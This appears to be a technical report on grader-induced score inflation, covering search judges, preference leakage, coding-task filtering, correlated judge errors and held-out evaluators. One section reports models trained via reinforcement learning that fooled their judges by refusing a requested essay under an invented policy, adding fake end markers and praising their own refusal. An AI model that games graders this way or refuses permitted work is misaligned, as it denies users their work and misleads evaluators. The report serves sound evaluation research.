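The search demonstration by Dietz and colleagues is more extreme because it used the same grades both to choose and to evaluate. The data came from the 2024 retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) track at TREC, an annual search-system evaluation that the US standards agency NIST organises. Participants' systems ranked passages from a collection of 113 million for 301 real queries.

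The judge was a tool from *UMBRELA* (2024) that prompts GPT-4o to grade passages from 0 (unrelated to the query) to 3 (devoted to the query and at least partly answering it). NIST's human assessors independently graded passages for 27 of the queries. Both sets of grades feed into nDCG, a score that is close to 1 when a system puts the most relevant passages first.

Dietz and colleagues took the 60 best submissions and re-ranked the passages in each by the grades of the judge UMBRELA. The submissions then scored higher under human grading, so the judge is useful as a component of a search system. But UMBRELA's grades made the systems look almost perfect. Twelve of them scored above 0.95 by its grades and between 0.68 and 0.72 by human grades.

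Inflation explains only part of the gap of more than 0.2, because the human assessors were stricter than UMBRELA even before the re-ranking. On the 27 queries, they judged an average of 172 passages per query irrelevant, while UMBRELA judged only 108 irrelevant. The gain in human scores was real, but a developer relying on UMBRELA would conclude that almost nothing was left to improve.

UMBRELA also became worse at comparing systems. It disagreed with the human assessors about which of two systems was better in 8% of pairs before the re-ranking and 18% afterwards.

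### The dispute over replacing human assessors

These results are part of a debate over whether search evaluations still need human assessors. Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024) concluded in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* that UMBRELA can replace them. They based this on a realistic trial with 77 submissions from 19 teams and experienced assessors whose judgments are the standard in academic search research. They collected the queries from Bing's logs shortly before the deadline, so GPT-4o is unlikely to have seen relevance grades for those queries in training.

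UMBRELA and the assessors ranked the submissions in nearly the same order, with a Kendall's tau of 0.89 (1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones). Giving assessors help from UMBRELA didn't bring the rankings any closer to the fully manual ones, so combining human and automatic grading seemed to offer little benefit for its cost. UMBRELA could also grade all 301 queries, over ten times as many as the assessors covered manually.

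Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, reply that the overall correlation is reassuring mainly because bad systems are easy to spot. Researchers usually need to know whether a new system beats the best existing ones, but among the top 20 submissions tau was only 0.51. The system that UMBRELA ranked first came fifth with the human assessors.

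Clarke and Dietz's strongest evidence is a submission that a team including Clarke built to exploit automatic grading. The team collected the top 20 passages from each of 15 preliminary searches, had GPT-4o grade them, and then had it compare the best ones in pairs. The submission ranked fifth under UMBRELA and 28th under the human assessors. The team didn't need UMBRELA's exact prompt to do this. Clarke and Dietz argue that well-meaning developers will end up building similar systems, because the rules allow any automatic re-ranking and no re-ranking can score higher than one based on the evaluator's own grades.

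Using a judge inside the system doesn't always distort the evaluation, however. When the same team re-ranked the organisers' baseline with another language-model prompt, the baseline's rank improved at least as much under the human assessors (ninth to fourth) as under UMBRELA (seventh to third).

Most of the disagreement about the top systems was there before anyone used UMBRELA as a re-ranker. After Dietz and colleagues re-ranked everything, tau among the top 20 fell from 0.51 to 0.44, so the share of pairs in dispute rose only from 24% to 28%. Clarke and Dietz also report a tau of −0.40 for the top five, but that figure is uncertain because five systems make only ten pairs and the human scores are based on 27 queries.

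Much of the dispute is about which systems the judge will have to assess. Upadhyay and colleagues showed that UMBRELA works well when few of the systems contain a similar judge. Clarke and Dietz worry about what happens when most of them do, and the 2024 correlation can't show whether UMBRELA would still work then. Nick Craswell of Microsoft, who co-wrote the original study, also co-wrote the later paper by Dietz and colleagues. They accept automatic judges only if researchers check the judge against recent human judgments and show that it hasn't influenced the systems under test.

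### When the judge writes the training data

In the chat experiments by Li and colleagues, the judge model generated the training answers instead of filtering them. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. Li and colleagues then trained a separate copy of a smaller model, called a student, on each set of answers. The three large models each compared the students' answers to two sets of open-ended questions.

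To measure the bias, Li and colleagues defined a preference leakage score for each pair of judges, i and j. WR(i, j) is the win rate that judge j gives to the student of model i, and AVG(i, j) is the average of the win rates that the two judges give that student:

score = ½ × [(WR(i, i) − AVG(i, j)) / AVG(i, j) + (WR(j, j) − AVG(j, i)) / AVG(j, i)]

In one comparison, GPT-4o's student beat Gemini's student 55.1% of the time when GPT-4o was the judge and 36.8% of the time when Gemini was, so changing the judge turned a clear loss into a win. The average of the two win rates is 45.95%, and the rate with GPT-4o as judge is 19.9% above it. By the same calculation, the win rate for Gemini's student with Gemini as judge is 16.9% above that student's average. The mean of these two percentages gives a score of 18.4%. When two students are closely matched, the score is roughly the number of percentage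 points by which the win rate changes when the judge changes.

The averages over both question sets vary widely:

| Judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

A score near zero doesn't prove that GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 are unbiased, because the score can't detect a shared preference that leads both judges to overrate both students. Human annotators also compared answers to 100 of the questions. Gemini was the most biased of the three judges relative to the human judgments, and Llama was the least.

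The setup closest to filtering comes from the study's comparison of training methods. Li and colleagues first trained the student on human-written data, then used preference optimisation to train it on the judge's choices between two existing answers to each prompt. For the Mistral students with GPT-4o and Gemini as judges, the score fell from 23.6% to 5.2%. A judge that picks one of two answers has much less influence on style than one that writes every word, but the training method also changed, so the drop may not be due to the judge's role alone. A filter that picks from 16 answers would probably have more influence than one that picks from two.

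The bias persisted when a student model wrote the answers used to train a new student, with a score of 19% to 22%. A record of which models influenced a new one should therefore include the teachers of any earlier models whose outputs it was trained on. The score fell to 8.9% when the judge was a different model from the teacher's series, such as GPT-4 Turbo for GPT-4o, and to 2.8% when it was an older model from the same family, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo.

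Much of the effect came from the style and formatting of the students' answers. When another model rewrote the answers to remove distinctive style while keeping the content, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing distinctive formatting reduced it by almost the same amount. Bias was smallest on mathematical questions.

These figures don't show how much of a gain is real, because the experiment compared students only with each other, not with the models before training. They do show how large an error can become when a model learns to write in a style that its judge scores higher.

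### Filtering coding tasks by pass rate

Code seems safer because the grader runs tests. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, November 2026) reports the results of training a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning on different sets of 512 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks from real software projects. The model reads a bug report and writes a patch, and hidden tests decide whether it earns a reward.

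One set was a sample of the original tasks. Another was filtered in a common way, by dropping the tasks that the untrained model failed in all eight attempts. For a third set, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol audited the tests, and the researchers repaired or removed tasks whose tests rejected correct patches. The last column of the table shows the average gain over the untrained model on two held-out benchmarks, in percentage points.

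| Training tasks | Untrained model's pass rate | Average reward during training | Held-out gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.3% | 52.1% | 1.4 |
| Filtered by pass rate | 56.8% | 60.6% | 0.9 |
| Audited | 49.8% | 57.8% | 3.9 |

The filtered set produced the highest training reward and the smallest held-out gain. Its reward was 8.5 points higher than the original set's, but the untrained model's pass rate was also 8.5 points higher, so the easier tasks account for the whole difference. After subtracting the untrained model's pass rate, the increase in reward is 3.8 points for both the original and the filtered tasks and 8.0 for the audited ones. These increases match the held-out results much more closely than the raw rewards do.

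Zhang and colleagues trained three models on each set, and one of the three filtered runs ended 5.7 points below the untrained model on one benchmark. Without that run, the filtered set's average gain would be 2.3 points, more than the original set's, so it would be wrong to conclude that the filter did harm.

The audit explains why the filter achieved so little. Of the original tasks that the untrained model never solved, 74% had a test that rejects correct patches, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. Dropping the never-solved tasks removed 40% of the faulty ones but kept every faulty task that the model sometimes solved. A task the model never solves gives it almost nothing to learn from, so the filter removed only 4% of the training signal that came from faulty tasks.

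Zhang and colleagues also looked for false positives. About a quarter of the patches that passed the tests on audited tasks broke something that the tests didn't check. The researchers then wrote extra tests for 143 tasks and regraded the patches from training, which rejected about 19% of those that had earned a reward. That share stayed about the same throughout training, so although the rewards were too high, there was no sign that the model was learning to exploit gaps in the original tests. The wrong patches may have had too little in common for the model to learn a pattern, or 80 training steps may have been too few.

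The researchers then trained on the stricter tests. The model's reward on those 143 tasks was about 13 points lower, but nearly all of the drop came from the stricter grading rather than from changes in what the model wrote. Scores on the held-out benchmarks didn't change detectably, but those benchmarks' tests also accept some wrong patches, so they couldn't have shown whether the model now wrote fewer.

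### What predicts the size of the inflation

Strong selection doesn't necessarily produce large inflation. Decoding kept one candidate in 20 and distorted the scores more than the translation filters, which kept one example in 125. A fine-tuned model picks up only what the selected examples have in common, whereas in decoding the evaluator scores the selected sentences themselves, with all their errors.

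The inflation probably also depends on how much room the model has for real improvement. Gemma-2B was a weak translator, so it could learn a lot from better data. Tower-v2 was already strong, and its candidates were probably closer in quality, so grader error would account for more of each winner's lead. The two translation experiments differ in both the grader's role and the model's strength, so they can't show which mattered more. The toxicity study, which kept the model's size and design fixed, suggests a similar pattern. Filtering brought real improvement while plenty of toxic text remained, but the classifier's errors dominated once little was left.

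Inflation was also larger where the grader responded to style. The chat judges disagreed most about open-ended writing and least about mathematics. Style doesn't affect code tests, but their scores were misleading for other reasons, such as task difficulty and gaps in what the tests check.

None of these designs can fully distinguish graders that agree because they are right from graders that share an error. The neural translation metrics may all show a gain from filtering because the translations improved, or because the metrics were trained on similar data. Disagreement between graders doesn't always mean inflation either. BLEU can give a good paraphrase a low score, and human search assessors can be stricter than a language model. It is even harder to tell whether a higher score for style is inflation, since some readers may prefer the style that a judge rewards.

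The figures may also understate the inflation in expert iteration. None of these studies filtered, trained and filtered again with the same grader, so they show at most the inflation from one round.

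## Choosing a held-out evaluator whose errors are different

Two graders may both show a gain because the model improved or because the graders make the same errors. To make shared errors an unlikely explanation, a held-out evaluator needs to be accurate and share few errors with the filter grader. By the formula for a second grader, the inflation left in the evaluator's score depends on the spread of its errors and their correlation with the filter grader's errors.

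Both conditions have to hold on the trained model's outputs. Training changes what a model writes, so two graders whose errors are unrelated on ordinary text may still both overrate a habit the model has picked up.

An evaluator with a different name or vendor may still share many of the grader's errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated relationship between the two, so a record of which models influenced each other would have listed them as having "no known link".

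### Why agreement does not show independence

Developers often defend a grader by showing that a second one agrees with it. *From Procedures to Permissions*, for example, reports 91% agreement between the filter and GPT-6 Sol, and concludes that the filtering doesn't depend much on which of the two models does it. That conclusion is fair, but the verdicts could still be wrong.

Two judges that are each right 95% of the time and err independently will agree on 90.5% of cases. Two judges that are each right only 80% of the time can agree on 91% if they make most of their mistakes on the same cases. A developer who sees only the agreement rate can't tell these pairs apart, even though one judge repeats 5% of the other's errors in the first pair and 78% in the second.

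To check whether an evaluator's errors differ from the filter grader's, the developer needs some outputs with trusted labels. The developer can then compare how often the evaluator repeats the filter grader's mistakes with how often it would do so by chance.

Kim and colleagues measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. For one set of 71 models, each question had three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would match a third of the time. On average, the models' wrong answers matched 60% of the time. In a larger set of 349 models, they matched 42% of the time, against 13% by chance.

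Models from the same company matched more often, by 2 percentage points in the smaller set and 7 in the larger one. More accurate models also matched more often, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. In the smaller set, accuracy mattered more than the company did.

An evaluator with a different design may still share many of the grader's errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary language-model judges with "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. On the errors that a decision model called Jev made with the most confidence, the language-model judges gave the same wrong answer in 96% of their verdicts, while independent errors would have produced 50%. For another decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 87% and 48%.

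On rating scales, the judges also agreed more with one another than with the human labels. Noise in the human labels could explain this, but most of the judges also marked more strictly than people do, which could explain it too.

### How many independent judges a panel is worth

A common response to doubts about one judge is to use several. The effective number of judges expresses how much independent information such a panel contains. If k judges have errors with the same variance and an average pairwise correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is (1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k times that of a single judge. For n independent judges it would be 1/n. Setting the two equal gives

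effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

Four judges with a correlation of ρ = 0.5 are equivalent to 4 / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 1.6 independent judges. A hundred are equivalent to 1.98, and adding more can never raise this above 1/ρ = 2.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimates how many independent votes nine models from seven families provide. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority view of 100 human annotators served as the correct answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so their nine votes were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes.

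The nine-judge panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. A majority vote of independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9% of the time.

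*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found a lower average correlation, 0.21, between the errors of ten judges, which were five small open models with two prompts each. The judges chose the better of two answers in pairs from RewardBench, a test set for graders. At that correlation, the ten judges are worth about 3.5 independent ones.

Hossain and colleagues found that stronger judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 averaged 92% accuracy on RewardBench, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.4 independent judges. Across all six leading models, the errors of judges from different companies were about as correlated (0.42) as those of three Gemini models (0.40). The correlation between a leading model and a small open one was 0.07. The researchers couldn't identify the cause, though adjusting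 for item difficulty barely changed the result on RewardBench.

The effective number measures information, so it doesn't predict how often a panel will be right. A majority vote of the three leading models was 93.3% accurate. A mixed panel of 11 judges was equivalent to 3.8 independent ones but reached only 91.5%, because some of its judges were much weaker.

Inflation depends on the errors that panel members share with the filter grader, not the errors they share with each other. If a panel averages its members' scores, the gain it reports is the average of the gains they would report separately. Adding four more judges whose errors overlap just as much with the filter grader's therefore makes the result less noisy but doesn't reduce the inflation.

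### Accuracy against independence

The strong and weak judges in these results present a real choice. A leading model makes few errors but shares many of them with other leading models, while a small one makes many errors of its own. For graders that accept or reject, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that puts both properties on one scale. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of wrong outputs that the two graders accept, and let ρ be the correlation between these errors. Then

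share of wrong outputs both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose the filter grader accepts 10% of wrong answers. The table compares two possible evaluators, with invented error rates and correlations close to those Hossain and colleagues measured.

| Evaluator | Correlation with the filter grader's errors | Accepts, of all wrong answers | Accepts, of wrong answers the filter accepted |
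|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.42 | 8% | 42% |
| Weak | 0.07 | 34% | 44% |

The strong and weak evaluators are about equally good at catching individual false positives, but they differ in how well they measure a gain. If training fills the model's output with wrong answers that the filter accepts, the strong evaluator's acceptance rate for wrong answers could rise from 8% to 42%, which would look like improvement. The weak evaluator's rate would rise only from 34% to 44%.

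The weak evaluator rejects many correct answers, so it detects only part of a real improvement, and its judgments are noisier. A developer who uses one needs more test outputs and enough labels to correct for its error rates.

Picking an evaluator from another model family reduces shared errors less than people expect. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models from five families on true and false claims, using probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models across families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so measuring a particular pair's shared errors is far more informative than checking whether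 the models come from different families.

One partial check for shared errors needs no labels. The developer gives both graders a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". If both graders accept both claims, they have made a shared error. The check misses cases where both accept the false claim and reject the true one, so passing it isn't evidence that the graders' errors are independent.

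### A ladder of options

Drug designers were early users of a series of evaluators, each less like the one being optimized. In *On failure modes in molecule generation and optimization*, Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019) studied programs that design molecules to score well on a classifier, which predicts whether a molecule will act on a chosen protein. They split the known molecules into two halves and trained the classifier on one. They then trained two more classifiers, a "model control" on the same half with a different random seed and a "data control" on the other half.

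As the programs ran, the classifier's score rose while both control scores lagged and sometimes fell. Renz and colleagues concluded that the programs were exploiting quirks of one classifier and its data, and suggested ending a run once the control scores stop rising.

Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, dispute the cause of this failure. They set aside a tenth of the molecules, enlarged that sample with close chemical relatives, and found that the classifiers disagreed about it before any optimisation. For one protein, the molecules that the main classifier scored highest, between 0.5 and 0.6, scored below 0.2 on the data control. This initial disagreement was enough to explain the later gap in scores. The failure didn't appear on tasks where the classifiers agreed well at the start.

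Either way, the score used for selection overstated the molecules' quality, as it would if someone picked the highest scorers from an ordinary pool. But a developer who wants to know whether a model has learned to exploit its grader should first measure how far the filter grader and the evaluator differ on untouched outputs with the same scores. Neither control could detect an error present throughout the database, such as a faulty laboratory measurement.

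Changing the evaluator's seed or data does the least to make its errors different from the filter grader's. Larger changes are listed below in rough order, and each helps only if it gives the evaluator something the filter grader didn't already use.

| What the evaluator changes | Errors this can remove | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Accidents of one training run | Everything learned from the data and the base model |
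| Training data | Quirks of one sample of labels | Biases common to the labellers or inherited from the base model |
| Model family | A preference for related models, and some habits from pretraining | Errors common to capable language models |
| Rubric, or no rubric | Errors caused by one set of instructions | The judge's own tastes and gaps in knowledge |
| Privileged information, such as a reference solution | Many factual mistakes, and some bias toward length and formatting | A judge's preference for its own answers, and mistakes in the reference |
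| Kind of measurement: execution, proof checking, outcomes | Preferences about style | Whatever the measurement leaves out |
| Human experts | Errors peculiar to machines | Tastes and oversights that people share |

Changing only the training seed does little to make a judge's errors different. When Hossain and colleagues trained the same Qwen judge with two different seeds, the two judges' errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Adding the second seed to a panel raised the panel's effective number of judges by only 0.11.

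#### Family ties

An evaluator's model family can bias its scores in two ways. The evaluator may belong to the same family as the filter grader, which is the case Gorbett and colleagues studied. It may also belong to the same family as the model under test and score that model too highly as a result.

Wang and colleagues tested the second concern with reward models and language models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. Relative to the reference reward, reward models scored outputs from their own family about 0.1 standard deviations higher than reward models from other families did. This bonus was present before any selection, hardly changed as the number of candidates grew to 256, and persisted through reinforcement learning without growing. At a KL divergence of 4, the share of the gain not backed by the reference reward was practically the same whether or not the reward model and language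 model were related, with an uncertainty of about 10 percentage points either way.

A fixed bonus cancels out when a developer compares a model with its earlier version, because both versions receive it. But in a comparison with a model from another family, a lead of a tenth of a standard deviation may come entirely from the bonus.

This result may not generalize, because the models were small and every reward model trained on the same preference data, to which the three families contributed equally. That design isolates the effect of shared pretraining and excludes other connections between models, such as preference leakage, which can produce much larger biases. An evaluator from another family is still the sensible default if it is no less accurate, but checking what text and labels passed between the models matters more than checking whether they share a family.

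#### Rubrics and privileged information

Rewriting the judge's instructions takes little effort and removes errors caused by the old wording, but it may do little else. In the panel of ten, judges that used the same style of prompt were no more alike in their errors on RewardBench than judges that used different styles.

There is better evidence for giving the grader privileged information, which is anything that makes grading easier and that only the grader sees, such as a worked solution, guidelines for a specific question, or a description of an image. A judge given a correct solution only has to compare answers, so it can grade problems it couldn't solve.

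*Graders should cheat* (Zhou, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of giving Gemini 1.5 Pro extra information for grading, such as reference answers or guidelines. Its accuracy on RewardBench rose from 88.1% to 94.4%. Some of that improvement may come from fitting the benchmark, since Gemini wrote many of the guidelines after seeing rated examples from it. On a set of difficult questions about images, the correlation between Gemini's verdicts and human ratings more than doubled, and Gemini matched the average rating better than individual human graders did. Reference answers helped more on these questions than guidelines or image descriptions.

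The extra information also changed the kind of errors the judge made. The share of errors that a preference for longer answers could explain fell from 73% to 64%, and the share that a preference for formatting could explain fell from 20% to 9%. But the share that a preference for its own answers could explain did not fall (43% before, 45% after), so a reference solution is more useful alongside a judge from another family than in place of one.

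If the filter grader used the same reference solutions as the held-out evaluator, the two share any errors in those solutions. The evaluator will then mark wrong answers correct when the model learned them from the faulty solutions.

### What an exact checker guarantees

More independent evaluators measure something other than the quality of the text. Exact checkers are the clearest example. Headings and confident prose don't affect their verdicts, which are certain, but only about the question the checkers were built to answer.

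A proof checker such as Lean verifies that every step of a proof follows from the axioms and definitions. If it accepts a complete proof, the formal statement is true, no matter who or what wrote the proof. But Lean cannot check that the statement expresses what its author meant. Suppose a developer wants a sorting program with a proof that it works, and states the theorem as "the output is in ascending order". A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this theorem. The theorem should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input.

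Contradictory assumptions cause a similar problem. A theorem about every even prime number greater than 2 is true whatever it claims about them, because no such numbers exist. A model trained on proofs that pass the checker could learn to look for flaws like these, and the checker would accept every proof that exploited them. The record of influence should therefore include whoever translated the problem into formal language, especially if it was a language model. Someone also has to read the formal statements, which is usually much less work than reading the proofs. An automated pipeline should reject proofs that add their own axioms or use Lean's "sorry" keyword, which stands in for a missing step.

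Test suites guarantee less, because a pass means only that the program gave the expected results on the inputs somebody thought to try. The program may still have broken something else, as some passing patches did in the coding-agent experiment.

If the test suite that scores the model also filtered its training data, every gap in the suite causes the same errors in both steps. A held-out suite needs new tests, preferably written by someone who works from the specification and hasn't seen the old tests. Two suites that one language model wrote from the same prompt may well omit the same cases.

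Measuring outcomes avoids some of these gaps because nobody has to list the requirements in advance. A developer can count how many of a model's bug fixes other programmers later had to undo, or test in a laboratory whether a designed molecule works. Such measurements are slow and noisy, and things other than the model's quality affect them. User ratings are also outcomes, but they again depend on taste, because a model can earn high ratings by being agreeable.

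Human experts can notice problems that no one wrote into a test or a rubric, but their errors are not independent of one another. On the task where nine language models were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, Kohli gives a corresponding figure of 5.8 for the human annotators, and between 4.0 and 4.8 on two similar tasks. Kohli's calculation treats the majority of annotators as correct, so it can't detect a mistake that most of them make. People may also share a preference with the filter grader, particularly if it learned from human ratings. In the image study, access to privileged information improved human graders' ratings too, though by less than it improved the language model's.

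### When a stronger judge is fooled as well

Many developers use a small, cheap judge to provide the training signal and a larger one to check the result. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta and Yale, shows how this can fail.

The researchers used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b as the reference judge, with its scores standing in for true quality. It scored a large set of answers from 0 to 9, and they trained smaller judges from the Qwen3 family on those scores. Some of the small judges gave a score directly. Others wrote out their reasoning first. These had been trained to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning, then trained further with reinforcement learning. Each judge then supplied the reward for training three language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Finally, the reference judge scored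 the trained models' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

With judges that didn't reason, the training judge's score climbed to the maximum of 9 while the reference judge's score eventually fell, a familiar result. Larger training judges only delayed the fall. With the reasoning judges that had imitated the reference judge, both scores kept rising, slowly at first and then steeply after about 700 to 1,000 training steps, which is a success by the usual standard for a held-out evaluator.

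The researchers then read the answers. One prompt asked for at least 350 words on habits that lead to success. The model, trained from Llama 3.1 8B, refused, citing a platform policy against writing essays. It then added a line marking the end of the response, a note praising the refusal as correct, and an invented policy banning exactly what the user had asked for. The researchers found the same strategy throughout the roughly 100 examples they inspected. They rewrote the reference judge's instructions several times to target this strategy, but the judge still gave these answers high scores.

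The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. Arena-Hard is a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a fixed opponent. The Llama model scored 89.6% on its creative-writing questions, ahead of Gemini 2.5 and just behind OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%, but 39.1% on its hard general questions. Another Llama model, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on the creative-writing questions and 86.2% on the hard ones. Its answers contained fake end-of-text markers and invented requirements that they met, and GPT-4.1 tended to grade the answers as if the user had set those requirements.

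The small judges' agreement with the reference judge did not indicate any of these problems. Liu and colleagues measured this agreement on ordinary answers, using a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

| Judge that supplied the reward | Agreement with the reference judge | Reference judge's score for the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low by the end |
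| The same, with the reference judge's rubrics | 89.7 | Low by the end |
| 8 billion, reasoning, no imitation | 86.0 | Low by the end |
| 4 billion, reasoning, imitated the reference judge | 85.9 | Very high |
| 8 billion, reasoning, imitated the reference judge | 89.3 | Very high |

The 4-billion-parameter judge agreed with the reference judge only slightly less than the 14-billion-parameter judge did. But models trained against the smaller judge learned to fool both, while models trained against the larger one fooled only that judge.

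The judges were still linked in several ways. The reference judge had labelled the training data for every small judge, so it wasn't a strictly held-out evaluator. The judges used to train the models that fooled it had also learned from its written reasoning, and may have inherited its weaknesses that way. GPT-4.1 had no direct role, but OpenAI made both it and gpt-oss-120b. Liu and colleagues don't report Arena-Hard results from another company's judge, so the study can't show how widely the trick would work.

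Inheritance may not be the whole explanation. Some judges imitated a shortened version of the reference judge's reasoning, averaging about 43 tokens (word fragments) instead of nearly 1,000. The reference judge mostly caught the tricks of models trained with these judges. A judge that is easy to fool rewards crude tricks, so the model may not move beyond them, whereas a judge that is hard to fool may push the model toward tricks that work on many judges. If so, improving the filter grader can make a similar evaluator less useful, even if no labels or text pass between them.

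The trick took hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning to emerge, so a single round of filtering is unlikely to produce it. But a larger judge with a similar design is still weak protection. The failure was obvious to anyone who read a handful of answers, and a program that counted the words in the requested essay would also have flagged it.

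## Deciding which graders to train on and which to keep back

A grader stops being a held-out evaluator once a developer uses it to filter training data. Most developers have only a few good graders, so they have to decide which to use for filtering and which to keep for the final evaluation. The most accurate grader would pick the best training data, but it would also give the most believable final score.

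We can compare the options using the formulas for best-of-n selection. Suppose a developer has two graders with independent errors, a strong one whose scores correlate with quality at 0.8 and a weak one whose scores correlate at 0.6. The table shows the true gain from choosing among 16 candidates, in standard deviations of quality.

| Filter | True gain | Evaluator left over |
|---|---|---|
| Strong grader | 1.41 | Weak grader |
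| Weak grader | 1.06 | Strong grader |
| Both, with the best weighting | 1.48 | None |

Keeping the strong grader back loses a quarter of the improvement. Keeping the weak one back loses about 5%, and its independent errors average out if the developer scores enough outputs. It needs about 1.8 times as many outputs to measure the gain as precisely as the strong grader would. The strong grader should therefore usually do the filtering, unless the weak grader shares many of its errors, because scoring more outputs doesn't remove shared error. Human ratings are often the most accurate scores available, but they cost too much to collect for thousands of candidates, so a few hundred of them are more useful in a final test.

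Holding back some of a grader's training labels reduces the achievable gain even less. Under the scaling law that Aouad and colleagues propose, setting aside a tenth of 300,000 labeled comparisons should lower the gain by about 0.4%, and setting aside half should lower it by about 3%. The developer can use the reserved comparisons to measure the filter grader's accuracy or to train a second reward model.

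### Rejecting finished models and training against a test

How much a grader's value as evidence falls also depends on how the developer uses it. Suppose a developer has a long list of training recipes, 10% of which produce a good model, and a test that correctly classifies 90% of good models and 90% of bad ones.

The developer could train a model to completion, run the test, discard the model if it fails, and start again with another recipe. Out of 1,000 models trained this way, 100 are good and 90 of those pass, but 90 of the 900 bad ones pass too. Half of the models that pass are good, compared with 10% of all models. The developer needs an average of 5.6 training runs to get each model that passes.

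Alternatively, the developer could build the test into training and penalise the model whenever it fails. If a small change would make a bad model pass, training will probably produce that change before the much larger one needed to make the model good. Nearly every model then passes, but still only about 10% are good. This result rests on a guess about how training behaves, whereas the 50% in the first case follows from the arithmetic.

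Training on a grader differs from using it only to test finished models, because nothing from a discarded model is used to train the next one. The test's mistakes still let some bad models through, but no model is trained to cause those mistakes.

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning does some of each. The filter only discards outputs, but fine-tuning then teaches the model any error that the grader always misses.

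Ordinary development also falls between the two extremes. Developers usually look at which recipes scored well, try similar ones, and keep the one that scores highest, rather than picking recipes at random and stopping at the first that passes. The more they use the scores to decide what to try next, the more the search resembles training against the test.

Rejecting models that fail a test works only as well as the test and the supply of good models allow. If 1% of models are good and a good model is only twice as likely to pass as a bad one, 2% of the models that pass are good. Requiring models to pass three such tests with independent errors would raise this to 7.5%, but graders' errors are seldom independent.

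The calculation also assumes that recipes succeed or fail independently. Recipes from one team tend to rest on the same ideas, so they may succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every recipe works, and otherwise none does. A pass on the first attempt still means a 50% chance that the model is good. But if the first model fails and the second passes, the two results cancel and the chance is back to 10%. After two failures and a pass, it is about 1%. A developer who keeps trying until something passes should therefore count the failures as evidence too.

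Training on the test can also be the better choice. The odds that a passing model is good are the odds before the test multiplied by how much likelier good models are to pass than bad ones. Training on the test usually lowers that multiplier, but it can raise the odds before the test. In the example, suppose that training on the test makes every model pass, which makes the test useless, but raises the share of good models from 10% to 60%. That is better than the 50% from rejection, and it takes one training run instead of 5.6. If the share rises only to 30%, holding the test back is better, provided the developer has the budget for the discarded runs. A developer who can do only one run gains little from holding the test back, because there is no other model to use if that one fails.

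Filtering with a grader often raises the share of good outputs. In the video-game experiment by Zhou and colleagues, a judge that wasn't used for filtering confirmed much of the improvement from filtering with the launch test. Training on a good grader can therefore be the right decision, even though the developer needs a different grader to show that it worked.

### How a held-out evaluator wears out

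Even if a developer never trains on a held-out evaluator, using it to pick the best checkpoint and then reporting that checkpoint's score can inflate the result. Suppose a training run leaves 20 equally good checkpoints, and the evaluator scores each with a standard error of 1 point. The highest score will be about 1.9 points too high on average, purely by luck.

The bias is smaller when all the checkpoints answer the same prompts, because random errors they share don't affect which one scores highest. If the random errors of any two checkpoints correlate at 0.75, the expected bias falls by half, to 0.93 points. The bias disappears if the developer decides beforehand to use the last checkpoint, whatever its score.

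This calculation covers one choice from a fixed list. Real development involves many choices, each informed by earlier scores. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, give a limit that covers all of them:

bias ≤ σ × √(2 × I)

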